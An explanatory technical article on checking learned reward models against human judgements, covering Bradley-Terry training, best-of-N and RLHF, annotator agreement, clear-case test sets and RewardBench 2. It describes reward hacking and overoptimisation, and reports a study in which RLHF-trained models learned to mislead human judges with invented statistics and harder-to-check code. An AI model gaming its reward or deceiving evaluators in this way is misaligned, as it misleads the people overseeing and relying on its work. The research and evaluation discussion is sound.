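# Checking learned reward models against human judgements of clear cases, and finding where they fail in the tails

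## Reward models and what a check on them has to show

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how highly people would rate the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to grade every response that training produces. It is best known for its role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that process into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy. Outside RLHF, reward models are also used to select training data and to moderate a model's responses in use, as *Adversarial Training of Reward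 Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) mentions.

Developers can often do without a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. As an example of a task that a program can't check, Lambert gives two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote in reply to the same request. Sensible readers may disagree about which poem is better.

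### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Typically, an annotator sees both responses side by side and rates them on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight-point scales, which force a choice because they have no midpoint. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had them rank between four and nine, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For some tasks, developers can build pairs without annotators, for example by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one.

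Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength as a margin in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing returns. So the label is usually of the same kind whether one answer is dangerously wrong or just slightly wordier. The labels also reflect annotators' habits. Lambert lists preferences for length, certain formatting, flattery, and responses that open well. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward these features as well as quality.

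The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

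If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 1/1.135$, or about 88%, so the model predicts that A wins 88 comparisons in 100. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 5 give the same prediction as scores of −1 and −3, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the formula doesn't constrain how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another.

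To fit the scores, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of a loss over the set $D$ of preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

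If the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the pair adds −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss. If it scores 2 lower, the pair adds about 2.13, roughly seventeen times as much. Training pairs that the model misranks by a wide margin therefore dominate the fitting.

Minimising this loss moves the model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates observed among people, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If 88 annotators in 100 choose A, the best-fitting score difference is about 2. The difference therefore measures how reliably people pick A, not how much better A is. Two responses identical except for one glaring typo could get very different scores, because nearly everyone would choose the one without the typo.

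A single score per response also cannot represent some patterns of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and it remains the default.

Instead of fitting a reward model, a developer can prompt a general language model to judge responses. Such a generative reward model, or "LLM-as-a-judge", receives the grading instructions, the prompt and the responses, and writes a verdict, often with reasons. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score below fitted reward models on tests built to evaluate reward models. The gap can be small. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, where a fitted model came first with 84.1 and a judge model second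 with 82.1. Rubric rewards give the judge more specific guidance. For each prompt, someone (usually another language model) writes a list of criteria, and the judge grades the response against it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. It includes a hard rule that the response must contain exactly five artefacts and a softer principle that the language should stimulate curiosity. A template for science questions calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights of up to 5 for essential facts and negative weights for common mistakes. All these methods still produce a score that stands in for human judgement.

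### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, selection returns the first and discards the other three. The policy does not change. Increasing N, the number of responses sampled, selects more strongly for high scores. On average, the best of 4 is at the 80th percentile of the policy's own scores for that prompt, and the best of 1,000 is at about the 99.9th.

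Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, over and over. Left alone, this process can drag the policy into repeated text, stray switches of language or plain nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective is

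$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ now stands for the set of training prompts and the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of how much more likely each has become:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

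The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If every response the policy gives is three times as likely as it was under the reference, the divergence is ln 3, about 1.1 nats. The penalty is large when the policy assigns high probability to text that the reference would almost never produce.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and the exact solution of the objective makes its effect visible. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives that solution as

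$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and differ by 2 in score, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ favours the higher-scoring one by 7.4 to 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Malik and colleagues used in training runs, the exponent becomes 40 and the odds exceed $10^{17}$ to 1. A finite run may stop far from that optimum, but it moves towards it. The penalty for a given shift in probabilities is the same whether the shift makes the responses better or worse, so whether training improves them depends on the scores being right.

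### Target, proxy and gold reward

The target is the quality people would endorse on careful judgement, which the reward model is meant to measure. Nobody can measure it directly for every response. A proxy is any measurable stand-in for the target, here usually the reward model's score. The score can differ from the target for two reasons. The labels may be wrong, because hurried annotators in a controlled setting may not choose what users would endorse on reflection. The score can also differ from what annotators would choose, because the model learned from a limited set of labelled pairs and must generalise to responses nobody labelled.

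Tracing where a proxy diverges from its target would take human judgements of thousands of responses at every stage of training, so experimenters often use a stronger scorer as the target and call it the gold reward. In one experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used the large reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward. They relabelled an existing preference dataset with it and trained much smaller reward models on the new labels. They could then compare each small model's scores with the gold scores on any response. This setup avoids further human labelling and allows exact comparisons, but the gold reward is itself a proxy. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the team attacked this 70B model and two other leading reward models, and reported success rates above 80% in finding poor responses that the models scored highly. Results against a gold reward therefore show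 how one scorer drifts from another, and reading them as results about human judgement requires the further assumption that the gold reward agrees with that judgement.

### When the score and the target come apart

Suppose a landlord wants clean stairs but has no time to inspect them, and so pays a cleaner according to how strongly the stairwell smells of lemon. Clean stairs are the target, and the smell is the proxy. The floor soap is lemon-scented, so for the first few weeks more mopping makes the stairs cleaner and the smell stronger. Then the cleaner buys an air freshener, which strengthens the smell without cleaning the stairs.

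Spraying to earn the bonus is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score by means that do not serve the target. As the cleaner replaces mopping with spraying, the smell grows stronger and the stairs get dirtier. This is overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the target stops improving and starts to get worse. The two can occur separately. For example, a cleaner who mopped as thoroughly as ever and added a little spray would be hacking the bonus without making the stairs any dirtier.

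Lambert gives similar examples from language models. Some policies drift towards long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. Others repeat rare tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) that raise the score because of some accident in the reward model's training. He distinguishes this overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was an imperfect target from the start.

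The landlord could have tested the lemon rule before adopting it by taking pairs of ordinary stairwells where one was obviously cleaner and checking which smelled more of lemon. The rule would have deserved to pass, but the test would not have shown how it handled stairwells where someone had used air freshener, because nobody had done that yet.

### Two questions for a check

A check on a reward model should first show whether its scores match people's judgements where people are sure, as the landlord's test would have done. Developers can check this against held-out judgements, which are human labels they kept out of the reward model's training. The cases should be clear, meaning that careful judges agree or independent evidence settles the answer, so that a disagreement counts as an error. On the goldfish poems, a reward model that departs from one reader's choice may only be matching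 another reader's.

The second question is whether that agreement holds for the responses that optimisation produces. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour whatever scores highest, even when the score is wrong, and the resulting responses can be quite unlike those in a test set. A reward model could order almost every ordinary pair correctly and still give its highest scores to worthless responses. Malik and colleagues conclude from their experiments that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training, although the failures they traced came from mismatches between the reward model and the policy being trained, rather than from extreme responses.

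A reward model that passes on the first question may still fail on the second. Lambert regards overoptimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is a learned model and never a full account of what people want. If he is right, a developer can answer the second question only for a stated amount of optimisation, meaning a particular policy with a given N, or with a given $\beta$ and length of training.

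## Choosing clear cases and collecting human judgements of them

Before testing a reward model on clear cases, a developer has to identify which cases are clear. A comparison is usually called clear for one of five reasons: a program or reference work can verify the answer, someone deliberately made one response worse, several judges independently picked the same response, one judge rated one response much better than the other, or experts reviewed the pair and reached a consensus. These methods differ considerably in cost, and each lets through a different kind of mistake.

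### What each ground costs and misses

When a program can verify the answer, each label costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can verify, and a checker will pass a correct result even if the explanation is unreadable. A weak checker will also pass wrong results, since a faulty program can pass two or three simple tests.

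A person or a language model can also make a clear pair, with nearly as little effort, by planting an error in a good response, so that it is known in advance which response is better. But the way the pair is made can leave a trace, which a reward model can pick up instead of the error. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point to such a trace in RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. In its maths pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after an "# Answer" heading. A reward model that scored boxed answers higher would do well on those pairs even if it couldn't detect errors.

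Agreement among independent judges works for any request, but its cost grows with the number of judges, and it misses errors they share. Experts cost more per hour and still often disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, reports that its own researchers agreed on which of two summaries was better about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparison. Discussion seems to have helped more than expertise did, but it also means the verdicts are no longer independent, and some of the 95% may reflect deference to whoever argued best.

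Asking how strongly a judge prefers a response costs one extra click. Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chose among four strengths for every pair, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives the ranking accuracy of its two reward models at each strength:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
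| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

On pairs with the weakest preferences, both models do little better than chance. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar responses, so we can learn little about a model from a low score there. The bottom row is the best argument for testing on clear cases. The safety model trails the helpfulness model by 7 points on all helpfulness pairs, but by 16 on those with a significant preference, because close calls no longer shrink the gap.

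Stated strength of preference is still a rough guide to which cases are clear. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response as before only 68.0% of the time. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons they had first rated "slightly better" (58.6%) and in 34 of the other 46 (about 74%). The team then tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs. "Much better" also doesn't mean the same thing in every workforce. In the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly gave verdicts around "better", while the other vendor's verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to commit to a preference, or that the second worked on easier prompts. A single cut-off for strength would therefore select far more pairs from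 one vendor than from the other.

### What unanimity does to a test set

Suppose three judges look at the same pair independently, and each has a 75% chance of picking the better response. All three are right with probability 0.75³, about 0.422, and all three are wrong with probability 0.25³, about 0.016. They are therefore unanimous on about 44% of pairs, and

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{unanimous}) = \frac{0.75^3}{0.75^3 + 0.25^3} = \frac{0.4219}{0.4375} \approx 0.96.$$

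A majority vote would keep every pair and be right 84% of the time. To get 1,000 unanimous pairs, the developer has to start with about 2,290 and pay for nearly 6,900 judgements. About 36 of those 1,000 labels will still be wrong.

Because real pairs vary in difficulty, requiring unanimity discards more of the hard pairs than the easy ones. If all pairs were equally hard, it would discard them at random and leave a smaller but still representative set. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with judges right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with judges right 55% of the time. The average is still 75%, but the judges are unanimous on 86% of the easy pairs and 26% of the hard ones, so easy pairs make up 77% of the clear set instead of half. The labels are also less accurate than the simple calculation suggests. Overall, 92% are right, but only 65% are right among the hard pairs that remain.

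*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has real figures of this kind. Three experts, from a pool of 16, compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. They were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was uneven across topics. The usual way to express it is the kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance:

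$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from guessing. With two equally common choices, guessing gives 50%, so 71.4% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.428. By topic, kappa ran from 0.503 for law and regulation down to 0.348 for the arts. A unanimous-only test set would therefore lean towards law.

More judges make the filter stricter. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. An automatic judge also did much better on the items where the humans agreed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also shows better performance where humans agree, in a small sample of 38 complete responses with four annotators each. Its automatic judge matched the majority label with a kappa of 0.70 and the unanimous label with a kappa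 of 0.93. Accuracy measured on clear cases therefore describes only clear cases, and a developer should report it with the share of sampled pairs that qualified.

### How far annotators agree, and how much of the rest is noise

Most recent measurements of raw agreement fall between two-thirds and four-fifths. *HREF* (2024) found 67.0% agreement across 11 kinds of task, even though it admitted only annotators who got nine out of ten easy pairs right. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, agreed nearly 80% of the time. A double-blind recheck of 5% of the 1,331 legal comparisons in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found about 80% agreement. Agreement is lower on hard cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each sampled item. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% of the time on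 responses that its makers had deliberately placed near the line between safe and unsafe.

Language models agree with each other more than people do, and in *TaP* their agreement rate was above 90%. But models with similar training can share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer than the same level of agreement among people who don't know each other.

Published kappas can look much higher than these rates, usually because of filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes its filtering step by step. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The raw kappa was 0.489, weighted so that opposite verdicts lower it much more than near misses. The team then kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, a pair rated −3,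 −1, 2 and 3 loses the −3 and is then dropped because the remaining ratings span four points. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping a further 22% whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which treats outliers the same way, reports a kappa of 0.890.

Some of that rise is automatic, because deleting the verdicts that disagree raises agreement whether or not those verdicts were right. Reviewing the labels a second time is harder but more informative. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor had at least two people review every annotation, and kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

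Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 3.58% in the first HelpSteer dataset, 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, which comes from online forums. These figures can't all be shares of random errors. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random errors, a scorer that always chose the better response would match only 61% of the labels. Yet Llama 2's helpfulness model matched 72.0% of the labels in the helpful part of that dataset, and its safety model matched 74.7% in the harmless part. Many of the suspect labels must follow a pattern that a reward model can learn, such as a taste that other annotators don't share.

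For a similar reason, a reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a ceiling. When two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the model can still be right. If all the experts were equally reliable and erred independently, 71.4% agreement would mean each was right about 83% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. The paper's system reached 65.68%, so more of its disagreement with the experts could be real error than a ceiling of 71.4% implies.

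### Labellers whose data the model has not seen

A reward model can match its own annotators by learning their habits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the workforce that trained it, because the result can't show whether those people's judgements capture what matters. In that project, the researchers and the hired labellers picked the same summary 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

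In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT team tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of labellers whose data they had not been trained on. The team split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labellers used for training and 69.6% on the others. The drop of under 3 points suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences shared across the workforce. A separate set of labellers, who had produced no training data, also ranked the finished language models much as the training labellers did.

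However, both tests drew on the same vendors. If that workforce shared a preference, say for a confident tone, the held-out labellers would have it too, and it would look like success. To detect such a preference, a developer needs judges with a different background, ideally people who use the system.

### When disagreement isn't error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' votes in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2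 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and a prompt with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some annotators missed or weighed differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

Standard reward models don't reflect this. When MultiPref's annotators agreed on a pair, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the strongest reward models at the time, predicted on average an 84% chance that the response it scored higher would win. When most annotators called the pair a tie, it still predicted 76%.

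How to handle an unclear pair depends on why people disagree about it and whose judgement the score should follow. Clinicians should judge whether a drug dose is correct, even if most laypeople disagree with them. Whether the assistant should refuse a borderline request depends on the developer's written rules, and if annotators split, those rules probably need more detail. On tone and length, the judgement of the person asking should count most. InstructGPT's labellers hadn't written the prompts and could only guess what the people who wrote them meant.

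It is best to drop pairs whose prompt is ambiguous or whose responses are both worthless, because no answer to them would be evidence for or against the reward model. Pairs on which people disagree because of taste are worth keeping in a set separate from the clear cases, with all the votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such votes as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response instead of only the winner. If three in four choose A, the label is 0.75, and the matching score difference under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward model that scores A higher by 4 is overconfident, even though it ranks the pair as the majority does. If the votes split between identifiable groups, such as beginners and specialists, the developer can report accuracy for each group.

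*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes that division to its limit by treating each user as a separate group. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a rubric of what that user wanted from the answer. For every question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote a "chosen" response meant to satisfy the rubric and a "rejected" one meant to avoid it. Annotators then rated how well each response met the rubric on a scale of 1 to 5. Average ratings across the three subjects ranged from 4.84 to 4.93 for the chosen responses and from 1.44 to 1.49 for the rejected ones.

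Gemini-3-Flash picked the intended response in about 98 to 99% of pairs when it was given the rubric. Without the rubric, no model exceeded 75.94% in any subject. Whether a pair is a clear case can therefore depend on whether the judge knows what the user needs.

Ma and colleagues wanted the two responses to differ only in how they served the user, but the rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 lower on general helpfulness. After training on part of the data, a simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" could tell chosen from rejected responses 61 to 65% of the time. The team reads this as evidence that style reveals little about which response was chosen. But several of the reward models it tested scored between 60 and 70%, so a modest stylistic cue could account for much of their performance above chance. Rewording every response barely changed the scores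 of the six models the team tried, which supports its reading.

The team also tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better responses when used. It used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small policy, and to train that policy by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. A judge model then graded the results against each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. These are higher than the correlations for two older personalised benchmarks, which were between 0.03 and 0.14, but with six models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The least accurate reward model on the benchmark, the smallest of the InternLM2 family, produced the second-best responses by both methods. Ma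 and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That many pairs makes each model's accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on only six models, so their claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts results is premature.

### Judges who are wrong together

Training against a reward model can lead careful judges to make the same mistakes, rather than the scattered ones assumed so far. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with answers they could check. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to say which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to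 decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The judges saw responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more when they were right.

Training raised the share of responses that judges accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. To see where the extra approvals came from, the team looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward model had learned from judgements of similar arguments, judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers on the reading task before training and 65.1% after. With a general reward model, trained on preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

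The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Errors in the responses had become harder to find. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics and quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. When the team trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

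The setting was harsh because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and the judges were wrong about 4 times in 10 on the reading task even before training. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people can do the task when they have enough time. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. The effect could grow or shrink with stronger models, which may argue better but may also be wrong less often. Later agreement figures can't settle this, because three experts who all prefer the same research report may be right or may all have been fooled by the same fabricated source.

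The 96% in the worked example holds only if labellers make errors independently. If a persuasive paragraph in a response misleads all of them, their unanimous verdict is no more reliable than a single labeller's, and optimisation tends to produce responses like this. Unanimity is therefore good evidence about ordinary responses but weaker evidence about a trained policy's highest-scoring ones. Those need to be labelled separately, with more time and some way to check facts.

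### Building the set

The developer should sample pairs without regard to how clear they are, then use the judges' labels to identify the clear ones. Hand-picking would fill the set with pairs that the picker finds obvious. Prompts should come from real use and cover a range of topics and difficulty levels. Responses should come from the policy that the reward model will score, because reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. For that reason, Meta collected new comparisons using its latest model before each round of Llama 2 training. The developer can measure the judges' error rate by mixing in some items with verifiable answers, without marking them.

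Judges see the two responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, how the reward model scored them, or how anyone else voted. Comparing responses side by side is usually better than rating them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them singly. When rating, some gave the lowest or highest mark to 10% of items and others to as many as 81%. Three judges per pair is a reasonable minimum. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, each judge says how strongly they prefer one response, can reject both, and gives a reason in a sentence or two. Judges may search the web but not consult a language model, and they should have enough time to check what they read. They should also judge a few pairs again days later, to measure how consistent they are.

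Pairs on which all three judges agree, with at least a firm preference, go into the clear set. The others go to two more people with relevant expertise, who each record a verdict before they read the reasons and discuss the pair. If the judges split because some of them missed an error, the corrected pair joins the clear set, marked as adjudicated. Adjudication is worth the extra work because it restores some of the hard cases that requiring unanimity removes. If the judges split over taste, the pair goes into the separate set with its votes, and if the prompt was ambiguous, the pair is discarded. The original votes stay on file in every case. This sorting is meant only for test data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that removing low-confidence labels from the training data generally made the reward model worse, though it did filter the labels used to choose between reward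 models.

Before anyone scores a reward model on the set, the developer randomly selects part of it to hold out, and someone outside the reward-modelling team keeps that part. It should contain no prompts from users whose prompts appear in the training data, a rule InstructGPT's team followed for its test data. Its labels should come from people who labelled nothing for training. Each time the team adjusts the model in response to a result, the pairs behind that result become a little more like training data, so the team uses the held-out part only to test candidates that are otherwise ready for use. Once its results have changed a design decision, the developer adds it to the open set and holds out a new part.

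## Scoring a reward model on held-out judgements

The developer runs the reward model on every response in the held-out set and compares the scores with the labels. Several measures can summarize that comparison, and they can rank two reward models differently. The developer should choose a measure based on how they plan to use the scores.

### Five measures

The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of two scores for the same prompt, so it can compare reward models that use different scales. But it counts a pair misranked by a small margin the same as one misranked by a large margin.

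Best-of-4 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores one correct response above all three wrong ones. Guessing gives 25%. This measure is closer than pairwise accuracy to what happens in best-of-N, where a single overrated response is enough to spoil the result. A reward model that gets 90% of the individual comparisons right can have a best-of-4 accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the model gets all three comparisons wrong on every prompt where it fails, and 70% if it gets only one wrong on each.

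Both measures compare responses to the same prompt. A moderator who blocks every response below a fixed score compares responses across prompts, and needs the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every cut-off, the share of good responses that pass against the share of bad ones that pass. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good response outscores a randomly chosen bad one, whatever their prompts. For example, if the good and bad responses to one prompt score 5 and 4, and those to another score 1 and 0, ranking accuracy is 100%. But the second good response scores below the first bad one, so only three of the four good-bad pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUC is 0.75. Bradley-Terry training doesn't constrain scores across prompts, so a high ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee a high AUC. Measuring AUC also requires labels that rate each response as good or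 bad on its own, which preference pairs don't supply.

A developer can also test the win probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. To check their calibration, the developer sorts pairs into bins by the probability the model gives to its preferred response, then compares each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs the model got right. The expected calibration error averages the gaps:

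$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its average prediction and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ its accuracy. If 600 pairs have an average prediction of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 400 have 70% and 68%, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 points.

Calibration should be measured on an unfiltered sample with all the votes, rather than on clear cases. If three people in four prefer A, a reward model that predicts 75% is right, but it will look underconfident on a set that keeps only unanimous pairs. Calibration also matters more for some uses than others. Doubling every score makes the predictions more extreme but doesn't change which response best-of-N selects. In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The developer can therefore correct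 uniform overconfidence by raising $\beta$, but overconfidence in a single domain is harder to fix.

A score margin is the right response's score minus the wrong one's. Margins are most useful when sorted with the most negative first. A margin of −0.1 may be noise, but a margin of −6 means the model assigns a 99.8% probability to the wrong response being better, and someone should read that pair. Before comparing margins between reward models, the developer has to divide each model's margins by the typical spread of its scores, since a model that scores from −30 to 30 will have bigger margins than one that scores from −3 to 3.

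### How RewardBench 2 is built

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first public leaderboard for reward models. Each item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the paper describes the reasons for the preference as subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or a false statement. By October 2024 the leaderboard ranked more than 140 models. The top model, which Wang and colleagues trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, scored 94.1, which left little room for improvement. Malik and colleagues built a successor, RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones.

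| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, some of them planted | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint | A program, then people |
| Maths | 183 | Gives the majority answer of several models | Give other answers | People checked every item |
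| Safety | 450 | Refuses | Comply | A language model with a rubric, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer an altered version of it | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Wrong answers | People |

About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with real users. The team started with about 3,000 prompts and cut the set down by hand. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. In one Focus item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses would be decent answers to different questions, because they discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

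The labels are most reliable where a program or a person checked each item. In the Factuality domain, by contrast, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude had therefore picked the response labelled correct on every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3% in that domain when the team later tested it on the finished benchmark. The test used different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a label is not very secure if it depends on a single verdict from a model whose verdicts vary this much.

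The Safety domain has a different limitation. The right response is always the refusal, so a reward model that preferred refusals to everything else would score 100%. High Safety scores are evidence that a reward model penalises dangerous compliance, but they can't be used to tell whether it also penalises helpful answers to harmless questions.

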